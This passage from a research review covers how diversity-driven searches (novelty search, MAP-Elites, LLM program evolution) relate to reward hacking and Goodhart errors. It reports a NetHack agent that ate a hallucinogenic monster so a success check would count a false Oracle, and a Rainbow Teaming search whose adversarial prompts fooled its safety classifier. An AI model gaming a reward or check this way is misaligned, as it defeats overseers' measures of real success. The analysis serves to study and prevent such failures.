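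Several training studies from 2025 and 2026 discuss variety and reward hacking together, often linking hacking with low variety. Variety may protect against hacking, but training on a reward can also cause both hacking and low variety. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that a model's outputs became steadily more alike as reinforcement learning raised their reward. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) shows mathematically that if one image has the highest reward and there is no penalty for moving away from the original model, an image generator's training converges on that image alone. This would happen even with a perfect reward, so low variety isn't enough to show that a model is hacking.

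Some studies treat a loss of diversity as a sign of hacking, so a link between the two is unsurprising. *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (2025) plots reward against diversity for several ways of training image generators, and infers how vulnerable each method is to hacking partly from how much diversity it loses. This shows at most an association between diversity loss and hacking.

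*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) does something similar with stories. Its measure of repeated phrases was 11.51 before training, 13.58 after training with a comparison method, and 7.52 after training with the new method. The paper treats repetition as a sign of hacking, but repetition within a story doesn't show how much stories differ from one another. The new method also changed both the order of training and the form of the reward, so the result doesn't show that variety reduced hacking. Models trained on their own judgements inserted stray non-English tokens into their stories, which is a more direct sign of hacking.

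*iADD* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by measuring the diversity of image generators at the same level of reward. It reports that keeping a model close to the original made it more robust to reward hacking, but that this model performed worse than one trained with the new method without that restriction. The experiment varied closeness to the original model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

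*GARDO* suggests that the cause runs the other way and that hacking reduces diversity. But it also includes a safeguard against hacking, which makes the effect of its diversity bonus hard to isolate.

The clearest causal evidence is the padding that Chen and colleagues saw in maths answers, and it counts against rewarding diversity. The reward encouraged the model to pad its answers, but the padding exploited the diversity measure, not the task's own proxy.

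*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) explains why a model might exploit a diversity reward. On a hard problem, a model may rarely find the right answer but can easily vary its answers. The method therefore caps the diversity reward, reduces its weight during training and gives it only for correct answers. That last rule would not have stopped the padding, because the padded answers were correct.

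These studies don't settle whether the counter-view is right, because none of them both changes only the variety of solutions at a fixed reward level and counts exploits of the task's proxy with a separate measure.

### When the search has no fixed goal

The counter-view assumes there is a proxy for the designer's goal, but open-ended search may have only indirect incentives, which Ecoffet and colleagues consider harder to control. The starting rules may be so far removed from what the search eventually produces that nobody can predict the effect of a small change to the rules. The search may also produce agents that learn and develop their own aims, much as evolution selected for leaving descendants but produced people who want sugar. Ecoffet and colleagues allow that there may be broader regularities that would make such a search easier to control.

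They compare two societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything they find, so they may also discover better weapons and publish them. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and restricts what they share, so the society may make little progress.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, develop this concern for agents built on language models. A fixed reward helps an observer predict what a system will do, since behaviour with a high reward is more likely. An open-ended system has no fixed reward to predict from. By their definition of open-endedness, if an observer stops learning about the system at any point, some later outputs will be harder to predict than earlier ones. A safety check on today's outputs may therefore reveal little about later ones.

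Their practical examples are less direct. In one, an agent deleted a user's emails after losing an instruction to ask first, but it was carrying out a task, not searching for novelty. The argument rests mainly on their definition and on comparisons with other systems. They don't measure whether open-ended searches cause more harm than directed ones.

Still, the concern shows that counting exploits can miss serious harm. An open-ended search scored only on novelty might discover a way to make a dangerous pathogen. That discovery could do great harm even if the score measured novelty perfectly.

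## Search for novelty alone and bonuses for exploration

Pure novelty search never selects on the score, so any exploits it finds matter only if someone later picks the best-scoring candidate. This does not hold for agents that get a bonus for exploring, because they also train on the task reward.

### What novelty search samples

*Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues, 2020) reports that novelty search tends to cover behaviour space evenly, with about as many candidates in each region a robot can reach, rather than heading for the edge and staying there as one might expect. It takes this from an earlier theoretical paper, *Novelty search*, which asserts that in the long run the method behaves like uniform random sampling of behaviour space.

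Novelty search pushes outwards at first, because the emptiest regions lie beyond the ones it has covered. Once it reaches the limits of what the robot can do, the edge fills up and any gaps in the middle become more novel. Doncieux and colleagues suggest that the population then keeps moving back through regions it has already visited, since coverage is never perfectly even. Unlike novelty search, the method they compared it with seeks the edge directly, because it rewards distance beyond the explored region and discourages any return to the inside.

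Spreading candidates evenly can still put many of them near the edge. Suppose each trait runs from 0 to 1 and every combination of traits is possible. With two traits, 36% of evenly spread candidates have at least one trait within 0.1 of its minimum or maximum, and with six traits, 74% do.

Covering behaviours evenly also makes rare ones common, like the strange gait that filled one of an archive's 1,000 cells. If such a behaviour is an exploit, novelty search is far more likely to find it than random sampling is. The comparison with convergent search is less clear, because optimising the score may lead directly to the exploit.

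In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013), Gomes, Urbano and Christensen mapped the candidates that the two kinds of search tried. Seven simulated robots started scattered around a 3 m by 3 m arena and had to gather into one cluster. The score was higher the closer the robots finished to the centre of the group. For novelty search, the traits were the robots' average distance from that centre, sampled every five seconds. The table shows the share of each search's candidates that fell into different regions of the map.

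| Behaviour | Search on the score | Novelty search |
|---|---|---|
| Robots stay still or wander without gathering | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| High-scoring, with the robots far apart early on | 1.5% | 8.2% |
| Other high-scoring behaviour | 14.8% | 3.4% |
| Everything else | 43.3% | 78.3% |

Novelty search produced fewer high-scoring candidates overall than a search on the score (11.5% against 16.4%), but more than five times as many in which the robots were far apart early on. In these solutions, the robots often drove to the walls first. A search on the score rarely finds this behavior, because learning it can mean going through many low-scoring versions.

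Here a diverse search found unusual candidates with high scores, as the argument for larger gaps requires. But the wall-following solutions don't look like exploits, because the robots really did gather. In one solution, they followed a wall for a while and then curved back through the middle, where they formed a loose cluster. In another, they stopped and clustered wherever they met near a wall. Gomes and colleagues point out that cockroaches also use walls to gather.

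### Mazes with and without an outer wall

The best-known successes of novelty search come from mazes. Lehman and Stanley report that in the harder of two mazes, novelty search found a robot that could reach the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while a search guided by the score did so in 3. Choosing parents at random succeeded in 4 of 40, so the score was no more useful than chance. In the easier maze, both searches succeeded in every run, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average and the search guided by the score about 56,000.

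Lehman and Stanley then removed two of the harder maze's outer walls, so that a robot could drive out into empty space. Novelty search now succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and score-based search in 2 of 100, but the difference was not significant.

In the closed maze, a robot can reach new places only by getting better at steering around walls. In the open one, it can leave the maze and stop somewhere new each time by driving off at a slightly different angle. The search can therefore keep finding new behaviour indefinitely without the robot learning anything about the maze.

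A robot far outside the maze is about as unusual as a candidate can be, but it isn't an exploit, because it is far from the exit and so scores poorly. Nobody choosing by score would pick it. In this case, searching for novelty moves away from ordinary candidates but mostly finds plain failures.

### High scores or failures at the edge

Gomes and colleagues found a similar problem in a second task, in which five robots had to share a charging station that could hold only one of them at a time. The score was:

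score = 0.9 × fraction of robots alive at the end + 0.1 × average energy

Average energy is measured over a 250-second run, as a fraction of a full battery. A full battery lasts 100 seconds at top speed or 200 seconds if the robot stands still. If no robot ever finds the station, driving at top speed scores 0.02 and standing still scores 0.04. The score therefore favours robots that hardly move, and these rarely find the station. In 10 of its 30 runs, the search for high scores never found a way for even one robot to survive reliably, although in another 10 it came close to the maximum score.

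The results of novelty search depended on the traits it used. With only two traits (the number of survivors and the average energy of the living robots), it consistently found solutions in which four or five robots survived. When the researchers added the robots' speed and their distance from the station, no robots or only one survived in almost all the regions the search explored. The one region in which the whole group often survived was among the least explored. Robots can move at many speeds, and at many distances from the station, without surviving.

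Outcomes with no survivors and outcomes with five survivors are both at the edge of this behaviour space, so the edge contains the worst candidates as well as the best. How often the search visits each kind depends on how easy it is to reach.

The first pair of traits, survivors and energy, also brings the score back into the search, because a search that spreads evenly over both traits will reach high scores even though it never selects for them. Suppose the simulator had a bug that counted a robot jammed in a wall as alive. Novelty search would then reward the first group with five jammed robots for appearing to be the first with five survivors.

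However, a trait that is correlated with the score doesn't always help the search. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot in the closed maze only by its distance from the exit, which is what the score measures, novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. Two robots at the same distance counted as alike, even if one was in a dead end and the other on the right path.

*Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (Mattson, Clark and Brown, 2023) compared novelty search with random sampling in swarms of 24 very simple robots. Each swarm had two types of robot with different control rules. Each method collected 5,000 behaviours, and a clustering algorithm sorted them into 20 groups. The researchers then labelled the behaviour of one representative from each group, using "random" for uninteresting behaviour.

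The researchers described behaviour using hand-picked measurements such as average speed, a neural network trained on swarms, or a network trained to classify ordinary images. Each of these three descriptions had two versions, one of which distinguished between the two types of robot. The table shows the percentage of representatives that the researchers found uninteresting.

| Description of behaviour | Distinguishes robot types? | Novelty search | Random sampling |
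|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked measurements | No | 32.2% | 38.9% |
| Hand-picked measurements | Yes | 38.3% | 28.3% |
| Network trained on swarms | No | 48.3% | 33.9% |
| Network trained on swarms | Yes | 47.8% | 35.0% |
| Network trained on ordinary images | No | 71.7% | 26.7% |
| Network trained on ordinary images | Yes | 60.6% | 26.7% |

Novelty search returned more uninteresting behaviour in five of the six comparisons. The difference was largest with the network trained on ordinary images and not on swarms. Mattson and colleagues think the search spent much of its time on behaviour that was new by the network's measure but wouldn't look new to a person. The percentages cover only the representatives, not all 5,000 behaviours, and depend on the researchers' judgement of what is interesting. The swarms also had no task, so uninteresting behaviour can't be read as a low score.

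These experiments suggest that most candidates that novelty search collects would score badly, unless the traits are closely related to the task. Exploits would have to be among the few that score well. The wall-following robots show that high-scoring candidates can also be genuine solutions that a search on the score tends to miss.

### Setting a minimum score

One way to keep novelty search away from failures is a minimal criterion, a condition that a candidate must meet before it can breed. Gomes and colleagues used a minimum score that rises during the run. In each generation, the algorithm compares the current minimum with the median score of the population. If the median is higher, the minimum moves a quarter of the way towards it:

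new minimum = old minimum + 0.25 × (median score − old minimum)

Suppose the minimum is 0.20 and the median is 0.40. The minimum then rises to 0.25. If the next median is 0.45, the minimum rises again, to 0.30. If the median then falls to 0.10, the minimum stays at 0.30. Candidates below the minimum get a selection value of zero, and those above it are selected on novelty alone.

In the charging task with four traits, this method reached significantly higher scores than pure novelty search. It found the same broad range of behaviour but spent less effort on groups in which few or no robots survived.

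A minimum score also brings back selection on the proxy. Suppose 1% of candidates are exploits, all of which pass the minimum, while only 10% of the honest candidates pass. Exploits then make up about 9% of the candidates that can breed. Above the minimum, though, a higher score brings no further advantage. If the minimum is 50, an exploit that scores 95 is treated the same as one that scores 55, so the search doesn't select for higher-scoring versions of the exploit.

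Gomes and colleagues also tried a weighted sum of the two measures, with 0.75 on novelty and 0.25 on the score, after rescaling both to between 0 and 1. With four traits, this too did better than pure novelty search. But under this rule a higher score always helps. If the exploit's rescaled score is 0.95 and the honest candidate's is 0.55, the exploit gets an extra 0.10 in every comparison between them.

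The condition doesn't have to involve the score. An earlier form of the method used fixed conditions the experimenter chose for each task. For a walking robot, the condition might be that its body stays above a certain height, which would rule out sliding along the ground. A condition like this excludes an exploit only if it tests for something the exploit fails to do, so it works best against failures the designer has already thought of.

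### Picking the best scorer afterwards

Novelty search doesn't favour higher scores, so its best-scoring candidate may appear at any point in the run and then disappear from the population. Gomes and colleagues therefore say that the experimenter has to save it separately. Saving the best scorer selects on the proxy, even though it doesn't affect where the search goes next. A rare exploit will therefore become the final result if it outscores every candidate that doesn't exploit the proxy.

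Lehman and Stanley's walking robots show how much choosing the top score can favour a varied search. Over 50 runs, the robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres. Those from the search on distance walked 2.88 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 1.04 metres. The best gaits went 13.7 and 6.8 metres, respectively. Each was about 3.8 standard deviations above its method's average, so novelty search's larger lead at the top comes partly from its wider spread. Nothing in these results suggests that the 13.7-metre gait was an exploit, but choosing the top score would favour an exploit in the same way.

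Novelty search does not reward improving an exploit's score after finding it. Suppose an exploit scores 60 when the search first finds it and could reach 95 after many small improvements, while the best honest candidate scores 70. Novelty search records the exploit at 60 and looks for something different, so the honest candidate still has the highest score. A convergent search that found the same exploit would keep improving it until it scored 95. Novelty search may therefore find more kinds of exploit but end up with a less severe one. This protection is lost if someone uses the archive as the starting point for a search on the score.

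Retesting the winner helps with only some errors. Gomes and colleagues ran each group of robots in 10 simulations, then ran the best group from each generation in 100 more. The extra simulations correct for groups that scored well because of a lucky starting position, a case of regressional Goodhart. They don't expose a bug in the simulator, because a group that exploits the bug can score well in all 100.

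A person can also guide the search. Mattson and colleagues showed someone the three most novel behaviours in each generation and let them choose which to keep. This produced an average of 16.7 distinct behaviours, compared with 12 when the person chose from 150 random samples and 8.7 for the best automatic method. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, novelty search solved mazes three to four times faster when a person chose promising robots than it did alone.

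Someone watching a robot might notice that it is jammed in a wall, which the score may not show. But these studies measured how much the search found or how quickly it succeeded, and neither counted exploits. People also typically tire after only 10 to 20 generations.

### Bonuses on top of the task reward

An agent with an exploration bonus trains on the sum of the bonus and the task reward. Suppose the bonus for reaching a state is 1/√n on the nth visit, and an exploit in that state gives a task reward of 1 every time. The agent's total reward is 2 on the first visit and 1.1 on the hundredth, when the bonus has fallen to 0.1. The bonus helps the agent find the exploit, and the task reward then gives it a reason to keep returning, whereas pure novelty search would stop favoring the state once it was no longer new.

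This combination can help an agent reach a severe exploit that takes many unrewarded steps to get to. This happened in NetHack, a dungeon game that shows characters and monsters as text symbols.

In *Motif* (2023), Klissarov and colleagues trained agents with a bonus based on judgments of progress by a language model, Llama 2 70B. The model compared pairs of messages from the game. For example, it preferred a message about a staircase and an orcish helmet to "It's solid stone", because the staircase might lead somewhere. It had no preference between "It's solid stone" and an empty message. The researchers used such comparisons to train a reward function, which gave the agent a bonus for reaching the kinds of messages the model preferred.

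One of the tasks was to reach the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down in the dungeon. The task's software checked whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent. The agent learned to meet this test without going to the Oracle:

1. It survived until it met a monster whose body contained a hallucinogen.
2. It killed the monster and ate it.
3. While it was hallucinating, the game displayed other monsters with the wrong symbols, which kept changing.
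4. It stayed near one of these monsters without attacking until the monster appeared as the Oracle.

The software then recorded a success, and the agent achieved about 40% success on the task this way. If success counts as 1 on both the proxy and the goal, each false success has a gap of 1, the largest possible. An agent that never completes the task by either route scores 0 on both, so it has no gap.

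Earlier methods had not found this exploit. Dharna and colleagues, who retell the case, report a conjecture that the agent found it because the bonus made the agent explore more deeply. This is plausible because the task reward gives nothing for surviving, eating the monster or waiting beside another one. Suppose the exploit takes four such steps, and an agent without a bonus has a 1 in 20 chance of taking each. It would complete all four about once in 160,000 attempts. If the bonus raised each chance to 1 in 5, the agent would succeed about once in 625 attempts, and training on the task reward could then make the sequence more common.

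But deeper exploration should also make the real Oracle easier to reach, so it doesn't explain why the agent settled on the false one. The hallucination may have been the easier route. The bonus also favoured what a language model associated with progress, so the case isn't a clean test of a bonus for novelty alone, which might have led the agent somewhere else.

*Motif* calls the result "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone can lead to bad behaviour when combined. This fits the idea that exploration and selection on the proxy have different roles. The bonus can get an agent through the unrewarded steps, but only the task reward makes a false Oracle worth finding. The boat in CoastRunners didn't need an exploration bonus to find its exploit, because it earned points for every target it hit on the way.

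## Search that keeps the best of each kind

MAP-Elites spreads candidates over behaviour space, as novelty search does, but it also selects on the proxy inside every cell. The argument for larger gaps needs both. Cully and colleagues tested both on their six-legged robot. After a million evaluations, MAP-Elites had filled 68% of the cells in the map, while random sampling had filled 38%. Its elites also scored higher, and so did its single best gait.

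### A separate contest in every cell

A convergent search picks one winner from all the candidates it tests. MAP-Elites picks a winner in each cell, and the user may then pick the best of them. The optimizer's curse can affect each of these choices.

Suppose 1,000 equally good candidates fall evenly into ten cells, and the errors in their scores are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 1. Each elite has the highest score of the 100 candidates in its cell, so it is overrated by 2.51 on average. The top-scoring elite has the highest score of all 1,000, so it is overrated by 3.24 on average. A convergent search that tested the same candidates would have picked it too.

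Severity is therefore the same for both searches if the user takes only the top elite. The archive adds nine more overrated candidates, which matters to anyone who uses the whole map. For example, a damaged robot relies on the recorded speeds of many elites to choose a spare gait.

### How one lucky run wins a cell

This error is usually hard to measure because nobody knows each elite's goal value. Noisy evaluation is an exception. A simulated robot may start each run in a slightly different position, so the same controller gets a different score each time. Its score in one run is the proxy, and its average over many runs can serve as the goal. Researchers can measure the gap by running each elite several hundred more times.

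MAP-Elites normally tests each candidate only once, even those it keeps as elites. Suppose the score from each run has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. A robot that averages 50 scores 65 in a lucky run and takes a cell. A better robot that averages 55 then lands in the same cell. It has only about a 2% chance of beating 65, and the algorithm discards it if it fails. If it succeeds, its recorded score is at least 10 points too high.

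MAP-Elites adds to the problem by making new candidates from variations of its elites, so a cell may receive many near-copies of the robot that already holds it. Near-copies tend to share flaws, and shared errors don't affect which of them wins. But luck can differ between runs, even for identical robots. If 100 near-copies have goal values with a correlation of 0.9 and uncorrelated errors, each with a variance of 1, the earlier formula for correlated errors gives the winner an expected error of 2.39 and a goal gain of only 0.24.

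Luck can also put a candidate in the wrong cell. A robot that usually stops near the middle of a room might slide into a corner once. If the corner's cell is empty, the robot fills it without having to outscore another candidate, and the archive records a behaviour that the robot rarely produces.

### Retesting whole archives

Engebraaten, Moen and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms*, measured this second kind of luck in simulated drone swarms. The traits were how often the drones visited each part of an area, how large a communication network they formed, and how much their estimates of a radio transmitter's position varied. Together, these traits defined 10,000 cells. The score favoured controllers that moved the drones less. The researchers calculated it directly from each controller's settings, so it had no noise and only the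 traits varied from run to run.

Each search tested 40,000 controllers, using 1, 5 or 10 simulations per controller. The researchers then ran every controller in the finished archive 100 more times and moved it to the cell that matched its average behaviour. If several controllers ended up in the same cell, only one could stay.

| Simulations per controller during the search | Cells filled at the end | Cells filled after retesting |
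|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,937 | 700 (24%) |
| 5 | 1,957 | 724 (37%) |
| 10 | 1,841 | 743 (40%) |

With one simulation per controller, the archive seemed to hold about four times as many kinds of behaviour as it really did. The mislabelled programming puzzles also made a search look more diverse than it was, but here the cause was lucky simulation results. Running ten times as many simulations removed much of the overcount but produced only 6% more cells that survived retesting.

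The errors may also be worse at the edge of behaviour space. Engebraaten and colleagues ran a selection of controllers 1,000 times each and found that unusually extreme runs had often placed controllers in the edge cells. They suggest that MAP-Elites may favour controllers whose behaviour varies a lot, because these occasionally reach a cell that steadier controllers can't.

Noise can affect both the score and the traits. Flageat and Cully (2020), in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, added random errors to both in three tasks: a standard mathematical test function, a robot arm and a six-legged robot. Fewer than 20% of the elites from ordinary MAP-Elites were in the right cell.

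In *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023), Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues call an archive "illusory" if many of its solutions have wrongly estimated scores and traits. To correct an archive, they run each solution 1,024 times, place it by its average traits, and keep the solution with the best average score in each cell. One of their tasks used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and an archive of 1,024 cells. If every solution in the corrected archive from ordinary MAP-Elites were run once more, only about 13 would be expected to land in their own cells.

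### Keeping elites and breeding from them

These results don't show how much of the error comes from keeping a varied archive and how much from selecting on the score. A benchmark in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) helps to separate the two. It compares MAP-Elites, which breeds new candidates from its elites, with MAP-Elites-Random, which generates every new candidate at random. Both use the same kind of archive and the same rule for deciding which candidate keeps a cell.

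Both versions therefore reward diversity and keep the best-scoring solution in each cell. But only MAP-Elites creates new solutions from those winners, so the effect of selecting on the score accumulates over the run.

The benchmark used four simulated tasks: the robot arm, the six-legged robot, Ant, and a two-legged robot called Walker. Every method had the same number of evaluations in each generation, and the researchers ran each combination of method, task and budget ten times. They then tested every elite another 512 times and built a corrected archive from the median results. Their measure of overestimation is:

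loss = (recorded total score − corrected total score) / recorded total score

If the recorded scores in an archive add up to 800 and the corrected scores add up to 500, the loss is 300/800, or 37.5%.

MAP-Elites had the highest loss of any method in all four tasks, and MAP-Elites-Random had significantly lower loss in three of them. Flageat and Cully attribute the difference to MAP-Elites repeatedly testing near-copies of solutions until one scores well by chance. This suggests that much of the overestimation comes from repeated selection on the score, as the counter-view would predict.

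In Walker, the random version's archive had a significantly higher total corrected score than the MAP-Elites archive, even though the random version did not search for improvements to its elites. Its solutions also behaved more consistently from run to run. MAP-Elites had raised its scores largely by finding lucky runs.

The result was different on Ant, where the random version had no significant advantage in loss and its solutions behaved less consistently than those of MAP-Elites. The researchers suggest that erratic robots are more likely to land in hard-to-reach cells, and that the random version then does too little optimisation to replace them. Here, the reward for filling an empty cell seems to have preserved unreliable candidates, with competition on the score contributing little.

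Selection explains the Walker result better, and the pressure to fill cells explains more of the Ant result. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two, because breeding from elites also changes which candidates the search tests and how many compete for each cell. The benchmark also has no convergent (single-winner) search, so it can't show whether using an archive instead makes the top candidate more overrated.

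### What it costs to correct for luck

The obvious remedy is to test each candidate several times and average the results. Averaging 50 tests cuts the standard deviation of the error to about a seventh, but 20 million evaluations then cover only 400,000 candidates. On a real robot or in a slow simulator, repeating every test may be impractical.

Averaging can also make the search explore less. In the 2023 benchmark, testing every candidate several times gave worse corrected archives than ordinary MAP-Elites at the smallest budget. A robot that has just begun to walk may succeed only occasionally, and Flageat and Cully suspect that averaging rejects such robots before the search can build on them.

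Their 2020 paper introduced Deep-Grid, which avoids repeated tests by keeping a group of candidates in each cell:

1. Give each cell room for up to 50 candidates.
2. Pick a filled cell at random, then pick a parent from its group, with a higher chance for candidates that scored higher.
3. Test a varied copy once and put it in the cell where it lands.
4. If that cell is full, remove one of its occupants at random, whatever their scores.

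A lucky candidate can't keep its place for long under these rules. In a full cell, each arrival has a 1 in 50 chance of removing it, so its chance of surviving 100 arrivals is about 13%. A candidate that reliably belongs in the cell tends to have offspring that land there too, and it has more of them if it scores well. Over time, its descendants fill the cell.

In the three tasks from 2020, Flageat and Cully found that Deep-Grid misjudged only about 20% of its cells. They judged each cell by repeatedly drawing from its group, so this figure describes the group and not one chosen elite. The drawback is that Deep-Grid selects less strongly for high scores. The group's average falls below that of its best member, and the search has difficulty settling on the best solutions. In the 2023 benchmark, Deep-Grid was the best method overall for the arm, the six-legged robot and Walker, but did less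 well in Ant, which had the largest search space.

The best methods in Ant retested the whole archive in every generation and kept a running average for each solution. An unproven candidate can enter the archive, but retesting soon removes it if its first run was lucky. Each generation's budget must be large enough to retest the whole archive before testing any new candidates.

Changing how the search makes new candidates can also help. In *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains*, Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully (2022) studied a version that makes half of its candidates by random variation and half with policy gradients. The policy gradients use experience from many earlier runs to estimate which changes to a controller would raise its reward, so one lucky run has less influence. The solutions were about as consistent as those from methods designed for noise,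 and sometimes more consistent.

Grillotti and colleagues' method, ARIA, instead repairs an archive after the search has finished. It tests thousands of slight variations of a solution. It ranks those that land in the intended cell above those that miss it, and ranks the ones inside by score. It then moves the solution toward the better variations and repeats this up to 100 times. The repaired solutions become starting points for filling neighbouring cells. The table shows total corrected scores, out of a maximum of 1,024.

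| Task | Ordinary MAP-Elites | 32 tests per candidate | Best version of ARIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 506 | 534 | 722 |
| Ant | 118 | 307 | 766 |
| Walker | 67 | 169 | 248 |

ARIA used up to 430 million evaluations on the arm and Ant tasks, while one of the archives it started from had taken only 2 million to build. Ordinary MAP-Elites had the same maximum budget as ARIA and still did badly. With a larger budget, an uncorrected search can improve further, but it is also more likely to record a lucky run.

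All of these errors are regressional Goodhart, not extremal Goodhart, since they come from noise and retesting the same elite reveals them. This holds even if the errors grow towards the edge of behaviour space because behaviour varies more there.

### An archive that fooled its judge

An extremal failure occurred in a search for weaknesses in language models. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used a form of MAP-Elites to find varied prompts that lead a model to give unsafe responses, so that developers can test the model and make it safer. The archive had 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories and ten prompt styles.

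The first version scored each prompt with a classifier, a learned model that estimated how likely the response was to be unsafe. According to Mikayel Samvelyan, whom Dharna and colleagues quote, the search kept varying its prompts until some were so unlike ordinary text that they confused both the model under test and the classifier, which began to label safe responses as unsafe. The search favoured these prompts because they scored highly, so the archive filled with entries that didn't work.

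The proxy was the classifier's score, and the goal was a prompt that actually led to an unsafe response. The score stopped predicting unsafe responses when the text was unlike what the classifier was made for, which is the extremal pattern. Averaging repeated scores would not have fixed this, because the classifier could make the same mistake each time.

Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the score with a comparison. A language model acting as judge compares the response to the new prompt with the response to the cell's current elite and decides which is more unsafe. It does this several times, with the order swapped, and the majority verdict stands. They give two reasons for the change. Language models agree with people more often when they compare two responses than when they grade one. And once an elite reaches the maximum score, no later candidate can score higher.

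According to the account that Dharna and colleagues quote, a judge that makes comparisons was harder to exploit in this way. When Samvelyan and colleagues used this kind of judge, about 92% of the final prompts worked against two Llama models according to GPT-4, which had played no part in the search. On a sample of 100 cases, GPT-4 agreed with people 81% of the time, and people agreed with each other 83% of the time. Most of the prompts therefore probably really worked, though the comparison-based judge is still a proxy and could have its own blind spots.

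This is a clear example of a diverse search reaching a region where its proxy failed, but it doesn't show that diversity was necessary. A convergent search on the same classifier might have found the same weakness. The wedding-party model, for instance, found a weakness in its reward model without being rewarded for variety.

The archive may still have helped the failure spread. Samvelyan and colleagues found that their search worked better when it could adapt a prompt from one cell for use in another. A prompt that fooled the classifier could spread in the same way, with small changes to suit each new category. MAP-Elites could then end with a useless prompt in every cell, whereas a convergent search might end with one useless prompt or many copies of it. The user would learn little about the model under test from the full archive.

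A learned judge doesn't always fail this badly. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), MAP-Elites searched for varied opinion pieces, stories and poems, and a language model scored their quality. Human readers agreed reasonably well with its scores. MAP-Elites also did better than a search that kept only the 100 highest-scoring texts, on a human measure that combined quality and variety. Because that measure gives credit for variety, it doesn't show which search's texts were more overrated. The researchers found that reward hacking was more likely when another kind of pre-trained model scored the texts, so the choice of judge mattered even with the same type of archive.

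### Archives built from predicted scores

Some searches save time by using a learned proxy, called a surrogate model, to predict a candidate's score, and sometimes its traits, without running the full simulation. MAP-Elites can then test huge numbers of candidates on the surrogate, and researchers run the full simulation on only a few of them.

*Data-Efficient Design Exploration through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2018) describes one procedure. The researchers first run real evaluations on some initial designs and fit a surrogate to the results. MAP-Elites then searches each region for the most promising design, scored by a formula based on the surrogate. The researchers run real evaluations on a sample of these designs, add the results to the surrogate's data, and repeat. At the end, MAP-Elites uses the surrogate's predicted scores to map the best design in each region.

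Such archives should be a good place to test the extremal argument, because both the predicted and true values are available for the same candidates, and several studies have compared them. The table shows how often a candidate's true traits put it in the cell that the surrogate predicted. The distance between the predicted and true cells is the sum of the horizontal and vertical steps between them, so a candidate two cells to the right and three cells up is five cells away.

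| Task | In the predicted cell | Average distance from it |
|---|---|---|
| Designing mazes | 0.06% | 53.8 cells |
| Designing levels for a Mario game | 2.0% | 14.2 cells |
| Designing tests of human–robot collaboration | about 2–4% | 6.9 to 11.3 cells |

The first two rows come from *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (2022) and the third from *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2023). Both papers point out that the candidates usually land in roughly the right area and still vary in their true traits. An archive can therefore be badly wrong in individual cells and still supply a useful range of candidates for real evaluation.

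*Deep Surrogate Assisted MAP-Elites for Automated Hearthstone Deckbuilding* (2021) used the method to design decks for a card game. When the researchers played the surrogate's elites in the real game and built a new archive from the results, 44% of the elites kept a place in it. The surrogate predicted the decks' traits accurately but made larger errors in predicting their scores, which determine which deck holds each cell.

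Each of these figures is an average over a whole archive, so none of them shows whether errors grow towards the edge of behaviour space. Most of them also measure errors in the traits, which can put a candidate in the wrong cell without inflating its score. A direct test would subtract each elite's true score from its predicted score, then check whether the difference grows with distance from the surrogate's training designs. Distance from the edge would need a separate check, since a surrogate may have plenty of data near the edge and very little in some part of the middle.

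Either result is plausible. A surrogate has the least data on unfamiliar designs, and selecting the designs it scores highest favours those it overrates. But these methods also use real evaluations to correct the surrogate. An unfamiliar design that it overrates is more likely to get a real test, and the true score is then added to the surrogate's data. The classifier in the first version of Rainbow Teaming had no such correction, so the search could keep exploiting the same mistake.

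## Program search with language models

A program-search system usually runs every candidate, so it doesn't need a surrogate to predict the score. But the scorer may still accept a program that doesn't do the task. These systems select on the score and usually also keep a varied archive, and the argument for larger gaps depends on this combination.

### Where diversity enters the loop

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes the usual loop of editing, scoring and storing programs. The system tends to pick a high-scoring program as the parent, then gives the model the parent's code, the problem and a request for improvements.

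Systems can encourage diversity at several points in this loop. Many split the population into "islands" that evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best programs. OpenEvolve, a public reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, also sorts the programs on each island into MAP-Elites cells by their length and by how much their code differs. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) puts some top-scoring programs in each prompt, along with others drawn at random from the rest of the database.

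These systems don't always choose parents as evenly as basic MAP-Elites does. In the experiments by Ishibashi and colleagues, 70% of parents came from the top-scoring fifth of the population, and each island held at most five programs. If the top fifth is chosen separately within each island, it is a single program when the island is full, so an exploit with the highest score would be the parent of about 70% of that island's new programs.

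### An audit of 600 runs

The October 2026 audit by Oved and colleagues has the most detailed count of exploits in such systems. They replayed the logs of three archive-based methods on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 steps for each method on each task. The methods were OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve (an adaptive variant) and EvoX, which also evolves its own rule for selecting programs. For comparison, the same model, gpt-5-mini, wrote 8,000 independent programs for each task from the task description alone.

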